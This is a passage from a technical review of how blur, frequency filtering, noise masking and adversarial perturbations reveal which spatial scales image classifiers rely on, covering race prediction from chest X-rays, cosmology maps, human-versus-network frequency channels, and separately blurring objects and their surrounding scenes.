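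The filters work on the image's frequencies, which the software arranges on a grid. The centre of the grid represents the average brightness, and each step outwards adds one cycle per image. The filter diameter is the diameter of a circle around the centre. A low-pass filter deletes everything outside the circle, and a high-pass filter deletes everything inside it. The cutoff is the circle's radius, so diameters of 10 and 100 give cutoffs of 5 and 50 cycles per image.

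With low-pass filters, performance stayed high until the filter's diameter shrank to about 10. With high-pass filters, it stayed high up to a diameter of about 100, although radiologists could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. In a 224-pixel image, Gaussian blurs that halve the amplitude at these two cutoffs would have widths of about 8.4 and 0.84 pixels. If an X-ray is 35 cm wide, the cutoffs correspond to periods of 7 cm and 7 mm. Either detail coarser than a few centimetres or detail finer than 7 mm was therefore enough to predict race.

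*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of this study, gives results for narrower bands. The table shows the AUC for telling White patients from the others, with the diameters converted to cycles per image. The same type of network scored 0.94 on unfiltered images.

| Band (cycles per image) | Only this band kept | Only this band removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 12.5 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
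| 12.5 to 25 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25 to 37.5 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 37.5 to 50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 50 to 62.5 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 62.5 to 75 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

No band was necessary, and each was enough for a fairly good prediction. Even with everything from 5 to 75 cycles per image removed, the AUC was 0.82. (One figure caption in the preprint describes the filter sizes as radii, which would double all the frequencies here, but the methods define them as diameters.)

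Although the bands gave similar scores, the coarse components were individually much more informative than the fine ones. The coarsest band in the table contains about 410 frequency components, roughly as many numbers as a picture of 20 × 20 pixels. The finest contains about 5,400 and still gave a lower score.

The researchers also shrank the X-rays. AUCs were above 0.95 for images of 160 × 160 pixels or more, which can hold up to 80 cycles per image. At 32 × 32 pixels, which can hold up to 16 cycles per image, the AUC for White patients was 0.79. That range includes all of the coarsest band in the table, yet that band alone gave 0.86, so the result at 32 pixels probably underestimates the available information. The resizing test used a different network, and a network designed for larger images may train poorly on such small ones.

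Some of these tests retrained the network and others did not.

| Change to the images | Network retrained? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | Yes | High until the diameter falls to about 10 |
| High-pass filter | Yes | High up to a diameter of about 100 |
| Shrinking to 160 × 160 pixels or more | Yes | Above 0.95 |
| Gaussian blur | No | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Added noise | No | 0.74 to 0.80 |

Retrained networks did well with coarse detail alone, so, as with photographs, the low scores on blurred images could reflect either a reliance on fine detail or unfamiliarity with blur. The preprint doesn't state the blur width, so the result can't be placed on a degradation curve. The exact scores are also uncertain because the preprint's text and table disagree. The text gives the same ranges as the journal version, but the table lists 0.59 to 0.64 for blur and 0.64 to 0.72 for noise. The text's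 range for blur matches the table's range for noise, so the blur and noise scores may have been mixed up.

Banerjee and colleagues divided each X-ray into a 3 × 3 grid and trained networks on one square at a time to find out whether the signal for race came from one part of the chest. The top squares gave AUCs of 0.87 or 0.88, the middle ones 0.81 or 0.82, and the bottom ones between 0.60 and 0.75. Predicting race therefore didn't require the layout of the whole chest. The signal wasn't confined to one scale or location, which a threshold width from a blur experiment would not have shown.

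### Anatomy or the way the X-ray was taken

A signal at every scale could come from differences between bodies at every scale or from how hospitals take and process X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and disease labels reached at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Networks still performed well when all their images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. The researchers concluded that none of the factors they had measured could explain the result.

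Later studies give more weight to how the X-rays were taken. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), by William Lotter, links race prediction to technical settings and reports that correcting for them made networks less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. One of the main factors is the direction of the beam. It passes through the patient from back to front in a standard chest X-ray, but usually from front to back with the portable machines often used for patients in hospital beds.

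In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), researchers generated altered X-rays to see which visible changes affected a network's prediction. A panel of experts thought that one feature linked to race might reflect different proportions of two X-ray views. *RadDiff* (2026), which introduces a system that describes differences between sets of medical images in words, likewise found mainly procedural and contextual differences between racial groups, rather than anatomical ones.

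Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, removed the image's structure by counting how many pixels had each grey level and discarding the pixels' positions. Classifiers could still predict race from the counts, so some of the signal is available without any recognisable structure. The cause is unclear, because the counts might reflect body build as well as machine settings.

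Differences in how the X-rays were taken could explain why every frequency band was informative. Exposure affects both the overall brightness of an X-ray (low frequency) and its graininess (high frequency). The direction of the beam changes the apparent size of the heart. Researchers could test this explanation directly by repeating the band-pass experiment on X-rays matched for view, machine and exposure. The explanation also has to account for the networks' success at other hospitals, which it could do if, for example, patients of one race were more likely to have bedside X-rays at all of them.

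Even if X-rays reveal race, a network trained to diagnose disease may not use that information. Banerjee and colleagues froze the internal layers of a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race, which reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, ran a similar test with several precautions, including only frontal views and one X-ray per patient. Their AUC was 0.64 on X-rays from the same collection and 0.62 on those from another hospital. The two studies used different test sets, so the precautions may not explain the whole gap.

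Cropping the X-rays to the lungs reduced the AUC for predicting race at the other hospital from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely changed diagnostic performance. Increasing local contrast had almost no effect on either. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) found that randomly rotating, stretching, shrinking and warping the training images also made race harder to predict, and reduced differences in diagnostic error rates between racial groups by about 5%. Some of the signal may therefore depend on how the body is positioned and framed, although these distortions also change the size of every feature.

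### Removing scales from maps of matter

Researchers control how simulated maps of the universe are made, so they avoid the unknown differences that arise between hospitals. In *Interpretability of deep-learning methods applied to large-scale structure surveys*, Aymerich, Kacprzak and Refregier (2025) trained networks to estimate matter density and clumpiness from such maps. Gupta and colleagues had found that networks kept their advantage over the power spectrum after smoothing, but smoothing can't test whether the coarse detail is needed.

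Aymerich and colleagues therefore used a starlet transform to split each map into channels, each containing detail of roughly one size, and trained a new network for each selection of channels. The transform computes the channels from differences between increasingly smoothed copies of the map, much like the band-pass filter above. Adding all the channels together restores the original map. For comparison, they also trained networks on maps smoothed by different amounts.

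They measured scale in Mpc/h, a unit of distance equal to about 4.8 million light years with the expansion rate they assumed.

| Information kept | Precision of the network's estimates |
|---|---|
| Scales above 16 Mpc/h | Much lower, similar to the power spectrum |
| Scales below 10 Mpc/h | Slightly lower |
| Scales from 5 to 20 Mpc/h | The same, or possibly slightly higher |
| Pixel values in random order | Much lower, similar to the power spectrum |

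Unlike the X-rays, the maps had a most informative range of scales, between 8 and 12 Mpc/h, or about 40 to 60 million light years. Whenever the maps included these scales, the estimates were as precise as with the full maps. At these scales, the growth of cosmic structure changes from a simple process that equations describe well to a more complicated one in which gravity forms dense clumps.

As with the Hyper Suprime-Cam maps, this range depends partly on the survey's noise. It also depends on the pixel size, since the pixels were 4.7 arcminutes wide and the maps could hold little detail finer than that.

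The estimates remained informative even when the pixels were shuffled into random order, which destroys all spatial arrangement. Shuffling doesn't change how much brightness varies among the pixels, and this variation equals the total power at all the frequencies the map can hold. Shuffling therefore removes information about how much each scale contributes to the variation, but preserves the total. It also preserves the number of unusually bright and dark pixels, which carry information about dense clumps and empty regions.

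When Aymerich and colleagues gave the network the full set of frequencies instead of the map, its estimates became much less precise, although no information had been lost. A convolutional network detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, and neighbouring entries in a table of frequencies aren't related in the same way. The researchers trained each network only once, so their error bars don't include variation between training runs. Small differences, such as the slight improvement from keeping only scales of 5 to 20 Mpc/h, may be due to chance.

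### Hiding detail with noise

An experimenter can also hide detail, rather than remove it, by adding noise at the same spatial scale. This method, called critical-band masking, comes from research on hearing, where it shows which pitches interfere with a sound. Vision researchers later used it to study how people recognise letters.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, applied it to photographs of 16 kinds of objects. They tested 14 people and 76 networks in the following way:

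1. They converted 1,100 photographs to grey and reduced their contrast to 20%, so that adding noise would not push pixels beyond black or white.
2. They added noise from one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide, with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. The noise had one of four strengths, and some images had no noise.
3. For each band, they found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. If weak noise was enough, the observer was sensitive to that band.
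4. They fitted a bell curve to sensitivity across the bands. The researchers call this curve the observer's channel, and its width at half its height is the channel's bandwidth.

The human channel was one octave wide, with its peak at about 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier experiments had found similar widths for letters and striped patterns. The network channels were between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide, so noise too coarse or too fine to bother people still caused the networks to make mistakes.

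The experiment's design limits how precisely it can measure the human bandwidth. The noise bands were an octave wide and an octave apart, and each noise strength was double the previous one, so a channel half an octave wide would have been hard to distinguish from one a full octave wide. The difference in bandwidth between people and networks is much larger than this uncertainty.

The human channel corresponds to blur widths that many experiments skip. In a 224-pixel image, the half-amplitude frequency is 42/σ cycles per image, so 28 cycles corresponds to σ = 1.5 and 56 cycles to σ = 0.75. The table shows how much contrast remains at the two ends of the channel.

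| Blur width σ (pixels) | Contrast left at 28 cycles per image | Contrast left at 56 cycles per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 73% |
| 0.75 | 84% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 6% |
| 2 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.7% | Almost none |

With blur widths of 0, 2, 4 and 8 pixels, the step from 0 to 2 removes most of the channel. The curve then can't show whether accuracy fell at the fine end of the channel, at the coarse end or steadily across it. Adding widths of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.5 pixels would show this, although a sampled Gaussian is unreliable at the narrowest of these.

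People can still recognise objects without this channel. Yoshihara and colleagues' volunteers recognised many objects at σ = 4, where less than 1% of the channel's contrast remains. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that filtering and masking give different results for people. One possible reason is that blur leaves the channel nearly empty, so people can use coarser detail, while noise fills it with false detail that they can't ignore. If so, people normally use the channel but don't always need it.

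Networks with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias, and channel width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias. The researchers also tested networks on adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image, often invisible to people, calculated to make a network give a wrong answer. Training a network on images altered this way usually makes it more robust to such changes. The more of this training a network had received, the wider its channel was, so the training protected the network from adversarial perturbations but made it sensitive to noise in more frequency bands.

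### Reading frequencies from adversarial perturbations

Adversarial perturbations can reveal which frequencies a network is sensitive to, because an attacker who can change an image only slightly does best to concentrate the change where it affects the network most. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) calculated perturbations that changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. They kept the ones that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, split them into frequencies and measured the share of power in each band. They interpreted a larger share as greater reliance on that band.

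The team wanted to explain why some networks become more robust when trained to classify images while also matching brain scans of people looking at pictures. Matching scans of areas that process whole objects makes networks more robust than matching scans of areas that process simple edges. The team compared seven such networks with controls, including one trained to match random signals. For four of the six bands, the table gives the rank correlation between robustness and the change in the band's share of power. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the networks by either measure gives the same order, and −1 means that the orders are reversed.

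| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The correlation was almost perfect in the human channel. But there were only ten networks besides the baseline, and many properties could change together as the networks matched more advanced brain areas. The shares also have to add up to 100%, so an increase in one band forces a decrease elsewhere, which may partly explain the negative correlations.

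Shao and colleagues therefore directly changed which frequency ranges the networks relied on. They trained new networks without brain data and replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with altered versions. They left the striped patterns of one frequency range in place and randomly shifted the others. Each pattern kept its contrast, but only the chosen range still showed the object. They tested the networks on unaltered images.

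The training changed the networks' reliance as intended, but it reproduced little of the robustness:

- Networks steered towards the human channel became less robust, and stronger steering made them worse.
- Networks steered towards coarse detail were about as robust as ordinary networks or slightly more so. Their reliance had shifted much further than that of the brain-trained networks, which had gained more robustness.
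- Networks steered towards both ranges were less robust than ordinary ones.

When the team instead disrupted only the human channel during training, robustness fell, but by less than when they disrupted detail below 3.5 cycles per image. Greater reliance on the human channel is therefore unlikely to have made the brain-trained networks robust. The researchers think this reliance is a by-product of learning representations more like the brain's. Steering by frequency hardly brought the networks' representations closer to the brain's, which supports this view. The steered networks may also have learned different features from the same frequency ranges, since each range contains many kinds of detail.

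The experiment is also relevant to earlier studies that blurred training images to improve robustness. One used σ = 1.5 and attributed the benefit to coarse detail. Shao and colleagues point out that this blur leaves part of the human channel intact, so the benefit might have come from the channel instead. The steering results make the channel explanation less likely.

### Four meanings of reliance

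Filtering the test images, retraining on filtered images, masking with noise and analysing adversarial perturbations can give different answers for the same network. A classifier with two cues shows why. Suppose its score is

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of a coarse and a fine pattern in the image, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights the classifier gives them. Coarse patterns are usually much stronger than fine ones in photographs, so let a₁ = 10 and a₂ = 0.4. If the weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5, the coarse pattern contributes 10 to the score and the fine pattern contributes 2.

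| Measurement | Coarse pattern | Fine pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when a filter removes the pattern | 10 | 2 |
| Typical change in score from noise of strength 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Share of power in the best adversarial perturbation | 4% | 96% |

Filtering measures the weight multiplied by the strength of the pattern. By that measure, the classifier relies mainly on coarse detail. Noise measures the weight alone, because the same amount of noise does more damage where the classifier amplifies it more. An attacker with a fixed amount of power also puts more of it where the weights are larger, and the power in each pattern is proportional to the weight squared. By both of these measures, the classifier relies mainly on fine detail. (Shao and colleagues mostly limited the change to each pixel instead of the total power, but found similar frequency profiles with both limits.)

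A network with a wide channel therefore doesn't necessarily need detail across the whole channel to recognise ordinary photographs. It may be sensitive to frequencies at which those photographs contain very little detail. This sensitivity matters more than the fall in score from filtering if the network has to work with a noisy camera, but the filtering result is more relevant if the camera is out of focus.

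Retraining a network on filtered images shows whether useful information remains in them, but not which bands the original network uses, because the retrained network learns new weights. To test an existing X-ray network, researchers could apply the same notch filters without retraining it, as long as they allowed for the filtered X-rays looking different from its training images.

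## Blurring the object and its surroundings separately

All the filters described so far act on the whole picture. Blurring the whole image degrades the object's own detail, its outline against the background and the scene around it at the same time. The threshold width therefore depends on all three, so an experimenter can't read it as the size of the object's features.

As with the cat's fur and outline, the threshold width depends on whichever cue survives the most blur, and that cue may lie outside the object. If a network can recognise sailing boats by either their rigging or the water around them, and the water stays recognisable up to σ = 10, the threshold width corresponds to a period of 53 pixels, even though the network uses no feature of the boat that large. Networks do use cues outside the object. *Noise or Signal* (2020), which measures how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds,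 describes an earlier experiment in which researchers removed an object from a picture and models could still predict the missing object from others that usually appear with it.

Blur also mixes the object with its surroundings. At σ = 8, the centre pixel of a square object 24 pixels wide gets a quarter of its value from outside the object. At σ = 32, it gets 91% from outside, so its colour is mostly that of the surroundings.

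### Sharp objects in blurred scenes

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, blurred the object and its surroundings separately. They used 2,259 photographs of 1024 × 1280 pixels, each with one target object from one of 55 categories. The objects fell into four size ranges: 16–32, 56–72, 112–144 and 224–288 pixels across. Volunteers saw a box marking the object's location for one second, then the picture for 200 milliseconds, and typed one word to name the object. An answer was correct if it matched any answer from ten other people who had unlimited time.

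When everything outside the object's box was hidden, people correctly named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Showing the whole picture raised accuracy to roughly 70% for both, which was a 4.7-fold increase for the smallest objects but only a 1.1-fold increase for the largest. So when the object is small, blurring the whole image mostly tests the effect of blurring its surroundings.

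For the three smaller sizes, Zhang and colleagues then kept the object sharp and blurred everything else, with σ from 2 to 32 pixels. Up to σ = 8, people's accuracy was not measurably different from that with a sharp scene. At σ = 32, it had fallen to the level with no scene. People can therefore get the full benefit of context even when it is quite coarse. Part of the reason may be that the scene fell on the outer parts of the retina, which resolve little fine detail.

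They also ran the reverse experiment, blurring the object and keeping the scene sharp. For the two middle object sizes, this lowered accuracy more than blurring the scene by the same σ, even though a 144-pixel square covers only 1.6% of the picture. The effect may have been different for the smallest objects, because people's average accuracy over all conditions was slightly higher in the object-blur experiment (0.49) than in the scene-blur experiment (0.47).

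However, a given σ does more damage to the object than to its surroundings, partly because the object is small. At σ = 8, patterns with 30 cycles across the picture keep half their contrast, which is plenty for recognising a kitchen or a street. The same frequency is only 1.5 cycles across a 64-pixel object.

The problem is greater for CATNet, the network that Zhang and colleagues built for this task. CATNet takes two inputs of 400 × 400 pixels, the whole picture and an enlarged crop of the object. It was trained only on sharp pictures. The table converts the blur widths to the scale of CATNet's inputs, assuming the software squeezes the whole picture into a square input.

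| σ in the original (pixels) | Half-amplitude frequency (cycles per picture width) | σ in CATNet's whole picture | σ in CATNet's crop of a 64-pixel object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 0.6 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 60 | 1.25 | 25 |
| 8 | 30 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 16 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| 32 | 7.5 | 10 | 200 |

These widths are horizontal. In the whole picture, the vertical widths are a quarter larger because squeezing the picture into a square shrinks its height less than its width.

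As with people, the benefit of context for CATNet disappeared only at large blur widths, and blurring the object lowered performance more than blurring the scene for the same two sizes. But CATNet's greater sensitivity to object blur depends partly on its design, because a blur of the object is 20 times as wide in the crop as in the whole picture, while blurring the scene leaves the object in the crop sharp. The effect of scene blur on CATNet was barely statistically significant. Two other models, a segmentation network and an object detector, gained much less from context when objects were small, so CATNet's tolerance of blurred scenes may not be typical of networks.

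Further tests narrowed down what the coarse scene contributes:

- **Texture:** The team replaced the scene with a synthetic texture that had similar low-level statistics. It did not help people, and even lowered their accuracy slightly compared with no scene.
- **Layout:** They cut the scene into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 2 × 2 grid made no difference to people, but 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 grids lowered their accuracy. Only the 8 × 8 grid affected CATNet.
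- **Meaning:** They pasted objects into pictures of other categories. Both people and CATNet did worse than with no scene.

A blurred scene therefore seems to help recognition through its arrangement and meaning rather than its average colour or texture. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related to the object.

### Information in coarse scenes

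If a scene helps most when the object is hard to recognise, a network with a separate scene pathway should tolerate object blur better. Joshi, Haney and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contextual fusion enhances robustness to image blurring* with two ResNet-18 networks, one trained to label objects and the other to label places. They compared a classifier that used features from both networks with classifiers that used only one network's features. The 7,500 photographs covered 24 classes, and the object's bounding box filled at most half of each picture.

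With only the inside of the box blurred, the joint classifier was more accurate than the object classifier at almost every blur width. It was also more accurate with the whole picture blurred, especially for classes from different settings, such as dogs, aeroplanes and toilets. A scene can therefore still help with classification after the same blur has damaged the object.

Two features of the design weaken this conclusion. The joint classifier had extra trainable layers, which might have improved it even if the second network contributed nothing. The place network also received the object along with the scene, so it could have supplied a second description of the object. An earlier version of the study, *Contextual Fusion For Adversarial Robustness* (Akumalla, Haney and Bazhenov, 2020), mostly avoids the first problem because it joined the two sets of features and trained only one final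 layer. With the box blurred at σ = 10, the joint classifier beat the object classifier by 10 points when the classes came from different settings and by 5 when they came from similar ones, such as dogs, horses and sheep. The larger gain with more distinctive scenes suggests that the scenes supplied some of the information.

Katti, Peelen and Arun (2019), in *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations*, showed 11 participants 650 scenes without cars or people and asked how likely a car or a person was to appear in each. They then blurred the 640 × 480 pixel scenes at σ = 20, which made the objects in them unrecognisable. To check this, they ran object detectors on blurred scenes with and without cars and people, and the detectors' accuracy was below 5%.

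Features computed from the blurred scenes still predicted the ratings, with correlations of 0.61 for people and 0.48 for cars. Disagreement among the raters limited the best possible correlations to 0.87 for people and 0.94 for cars. Adding a list of the other objects in each scene raised the correlations to 0.65 and 0.60, so the coarse layout was only part of the useful context, especially for cars.

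Katti and colleagues also combined the scores of two existing networks with the ratings predicted from the coarse features. This raised accuracy at detecting cars from 82.4% to 86.2% for one network and from 83.5% to 87.1% for the other, and accuracy at detecting people by 1.4 and 3.7 points. The networks had received the same scenes at full sharpness, so they already had access to the coarse information but had not fully used it.

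These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. Relative to the width of the picture, Katti and colleagues' blur (a σ of 20 in 640 pixels) was wider than the blur at which scenes no longer helped Zhang's volunteers (a σ of 32 in 1,280). Katti and colleagues trained a model to extract whatever the blurred scenes contained, which measures availability, and the model only had to predict how likely a car or a person was. Zhang's volunteers had a fifth of a second to name one of many possible objects. Knowing that a blurred scene is probably a street is enough to infer that a car is more likely, but not to tell whether a small object at the kerb is a bicycle or a bin.

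### Blur that increases towards the edges

When people look at an object, they also see roughly a sharp object in a blurred scene, because vision is sharpest at the centre of gaze. Pramod, Katti and Arun (2018), in *Human peripheral blur is optimal for object recognition*, tested whether this pattern of blur helps recognition. They took about 500,000 photographs from 1,000 classes and blurred each one more strongly further from the centre of the labelled object. They trained a separate VGG-16 network for each of six blur profiles and tested it on new images with the same profile.

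| Steepness of blur, relative to the human eye | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy on training images |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| 0.25 | 49.0% | 61.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.7% | 64.8% |
| 1 (human) | 52.1% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 49.7% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 48.0% | 58.9% |

The human profile gave the best result, 2.1 points above sharp images. Blur only removes detail, but Pramod and colleagues suggest that this helps because sharp backgrounds contain details that resemble other objects. In one of their examples, a detector mistook a traffic cone for a person until they blurred the background.

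A simpler explanation is that the blur marks the object's location. The sharpest point is always at the centre of the labelled object, so a network can learn to look for the object there. Pramod and colleagues reply that, if so, a steeper blur would help even more. But a steeper blur also removes more of the object and the scene, which could outweigh the benefit of knowing the location. Centring the blur on a random point would distinguish between the two explanations.

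The size of the gain is uncertain too. It depends on the viewing distance used to convert the eye's blur into pixels, and the team chose 120 cm because it gave the highest accuracy. At 90 cm, the human profile still gave higher accuracy than a steeper or a shallower one, but the network trained with it had the correct label among its top five predictions for only 72.0% of images, compared with 73.9% for the network trained on sharp images.

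A separate test supports the general idea without marking where the object is. The researchers cut patches from photographs at different distances from the centre and trained simple classifiers on either their fine or their coarse patterns. Fine patterns were most informative at the centre and coarse ones towards the edges. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so this suggests that objects and their surroundings are informative at different scales, which a blur curve for the whole image combines.

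Other studies confirm that a sharp background can cause errors. *Reproduction of Lateral Inhibition-Inspired Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Attention* (2020) collects images that a network misclassified when they were sharp but labelled correctly once the background was blurred. In some of them, the background was itself one of the categories and covered more of the picture than the object did. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), removing the background raised one model's accuracy at naming objects from 62% to 71%, while another model did better with the background present. Blurring the background can therefore raise or lower accuracy, and these gains and losses partly cancel when the whole image is blurred.

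### Separating the two effects

The simplest way to separate the effects of the object and its surroundings is to test all four combinations, with each either sharp or blurred. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Context sharp | Context blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Object sharp | 90% | 85% |
| Object blurred | 60% | 30% |

Compared with the fully sharp picture, blurring only the object lowers accuracy by 30 points, and blurring only the context lowers it by 5. If these two main effects added up, accuracy with both blurred would be 90 − 30 − 5 = 55%. It is actually 30%, and the extra 25-point loss is the interaction.

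An ordinary whole-image test would show only the fall from 90% to 30%. Half of those 60 points depend on the context, but an experimenter might attribute them all to the object. The context accounts for 5 points when the object is sharp and 30 when the object is blurred. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) studied the second situation with extremely low-resolution images, in which the object's appearance alone is not enough and context becomes necessary.

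The data don't determine how to divide the 25 points between object and context. Many statistics programs average each main effect over both states of the other factor. This gives 42.5 points for the object and 17.5 for the context, the same split that Shapley values give. These averages add up to 60 only because each includes half of the interaction, so reporting all four accuracies is clearer.

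The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of measurement, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and a few points near the top may represent a large change. One way to check for this is to use odds, the ratio of right to wrong answers. The odds are 9 with both parts sharp, 1.5 with the object blurred and 5.67 with the context blurred, so object blur divides the odds by 6 and context blur divides them by about 1.6. If the two effects simply multiplied, blurring both parts would give odds of 0.94, or an accuracy of 49%. The observed accuracy of 30% is 19 points lower, so in this example the interaction isn't just a result of measuring in percentages.

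Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, using noise instead of blur. They asked vision-language models to name the object in a given part of a picture, and added noise to the object's region, to everything else or to the whole picture. They also used an image generator to replace objects with ones that didn't fit the scene, such as a piece of ham on an office desk. The table shows the accuracy of one small model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B.

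| Pictures and noise level | No noise | Noise on context | Noise on object | Noise on both | Expected if effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, moderate | 83.7% | 88.9% | 44.3% | 47.4% | 49.5% |
| Original, strong | 83.7% | 84.7% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| Object replaced by an unrelated one, moderate | 37.6% | 37.3% | 4.3% | 9.7% | 4.0% |

In the original pictures, the interaction was 2 to 4 points, far smaller than in the invented example. An intact scene improved accuracy on noisy objects only when the noise was strong, and then by less than 3 points. The interaction reversed for objects unrelated to their scenes. Hiding the misleading scene raised accuracy on noisy objects from 4.3% to 9.7%.

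The rise from 83.7% to 88.9% with moderate noise on the context is harder to explain. The noise may have hidden competing objects. It may also have created a visible frame around the region in question, in which case part of the rise comes from how the experimenters altered the pictures.

### Problems at the mask edge

Blurring an object separately from its surroundings requires a mask that marks which pixels belong to the object. The edge of this mask causes most of the practical problems.

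Colour can leak across it. Suppose an experimenter blurs the whole picture and then pastes the sharp object back. If the object has a brightness of 200 and the background 50, the blurred background has a brightness of about 125 at a straight edge, 74 at a distance of σ and 53 at 2σ. The supposedly object-free background therefore contains a halo in the object's colours. The solution is to average only over background pixels:

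blurred background = blur(m × image) / blur(m)

Here m is 1 for background pixels and 0 for object pixels. The division makes up for the kernel weights that fall on object pixels, so the background in the example stays at 50 up to the edge. The kernel becomes lopsided near the edge, so the conversion from σ to cycles per image holds only further from it.

Blurring the object in the same way, with an exact mask, removes its internal detail but keeps its outline sharp. As σ grows, the inside of the object approaches one flat colour. A giraffe becomes a plain giraffe-shaped patch, which a network may still recognise.

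Masking out an object can also leave its shape visible. Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, measured this effect in 102 networks that match photographs of the same individual jaguar. They divided each network's score on backgrounds alone by its score on jaguars alone. The ratio averaged 0.501 when they blacked out the jaguar and 0.396 when they filled the hole with generated vegetation, so about a fifth of the apparent background signal had come from the hole. For one network the ratio fell from 1.22 to 0.78. Using only the blacked-out images, researchers would have concluded that this network got more from the background than from the jaguar.

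A mask can even supply evidence for an object that isn't there. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes a picture of a garden spider in its web, from which the researchers had digitally removed the spider. A network correctly labelled patches of the edited picture "spider web", but when the researchers covered the spider's former location with a spider-shaped mask, the label changed to "garden spider". This was a single picture, but it shows why tests that cover parts of an image have the same problem.

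A box hides the object's outline but not its size or proportions, and a tall, narrow box is more likely to contain a person than a car. The box also includes some background. Any abrupt border, whether it follows a box or an outline, adds fine detail that was not in the photograph. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that filling a region with a constant colour tends to have this effect. Using blurred values can reduce it but may not remove all the information. Even a blurred region has a visible seam where it meets a sharp one. A gradual transition over several pixels softens the seam but leaves a partly blurred strip.

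Another difficulty is that the background usually has many more pixels than the object. This especially affects some models, such as the classifiers examined in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), which choose the label under which an image generator best reconstructs the picture. These classifiers add up the reconstruction error over all pixels, so a large background can dominate the result whatever the object looks like.

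### A more careful design

An experiment can deal with most of these problems as follows:

1. Mark each object with an automatic segmentation program and check a sample by hand. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), automatic masks overlapped with human ones by 93% on average, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. For a square object 100 pixels wide, this could mean an error of about 2 pixels on each side, so the mask should extend a few pixels beyond the object.
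2. Replace the exact outline with a simple rounded shape, so that the mask reveals less about the class.
3. Blur the inside and the outside separately, averaging only over pixels on the same side, and join them with a gradual transition.
4. Test every combination of several object and context blur widths. State σ relative to the object's width for the object and relative to the picture's width for the context.
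5. Repeat the test with the same mask over an object-free part of the picture. If accuracy falls, the seam or the blurred patch is itself confusing the network. This also shows how much damage a blur of that area does when it misses the object.
6. Swap masks between classes. If the network's answers follow the class that the mask came from, the mask's shape is giving information away.

The combinations form a grid, with object blur along one side and context blur along the other. Each row is a degradation curve for the context at a fixed object blur, and each column is a degradation curve for the object at a fixed context blur. The diagonal, where both have the same σ in pixels, is close to the ordinary whole-image curve but not identical, because a whole-image blur also softens the boundary between object and background. The difference gives a rough measure of how much the boundary matters.

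The experiment needs more images than an ordinary blur test because the interaction combines the errors of four measurements. With the invented accuracies above, the interaction's standard error would be about 8 points with a separate set of 100 images for each combination, and about 2.6 points with 1,000 images each. Using the same images for all four combinations usually reduces the error, and resampling whole images gives a suitable confidence interval.

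Blurred images are still unfamiliar to the network, and this problem is probably worse when only the object is blurred. Photographers often focus on a subject and leave the background out of focus, so most networks have been trained on many pictures with sharp objects and blurred backgrounds, and on far fewer with the reverse. Blurring the object may therefore hurt performance more partly because the resulting images are less like the training images. Retraining a network on all the combinations would reduce this difference in familiarity, but would also change which features the network uses.

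Some information also doesn't clearly belong to either side of the mask. A boat's reflection lies in the water, a lamp lights the wall behind it, and a hand around a cup shows how large the cup is. The object's outline belongs to both sides, since it exists only where the object contrasts with the background. When images come with captions or questions, the words also provide context, which an image mask can't isolate.

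Even a clean interaction doesn't show whether a network always uses the scene or uses it only when the object is unrecognisable, which is the problem of preemption described earlier. Placing a sharp object in a sharp but unrelated scene, as Zhang and colleagues did, can help distinguish these cases. If the unrelated scene changes the network's answers, the network uses the scene even when the object is clear.

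## Blur curves for models that also read text

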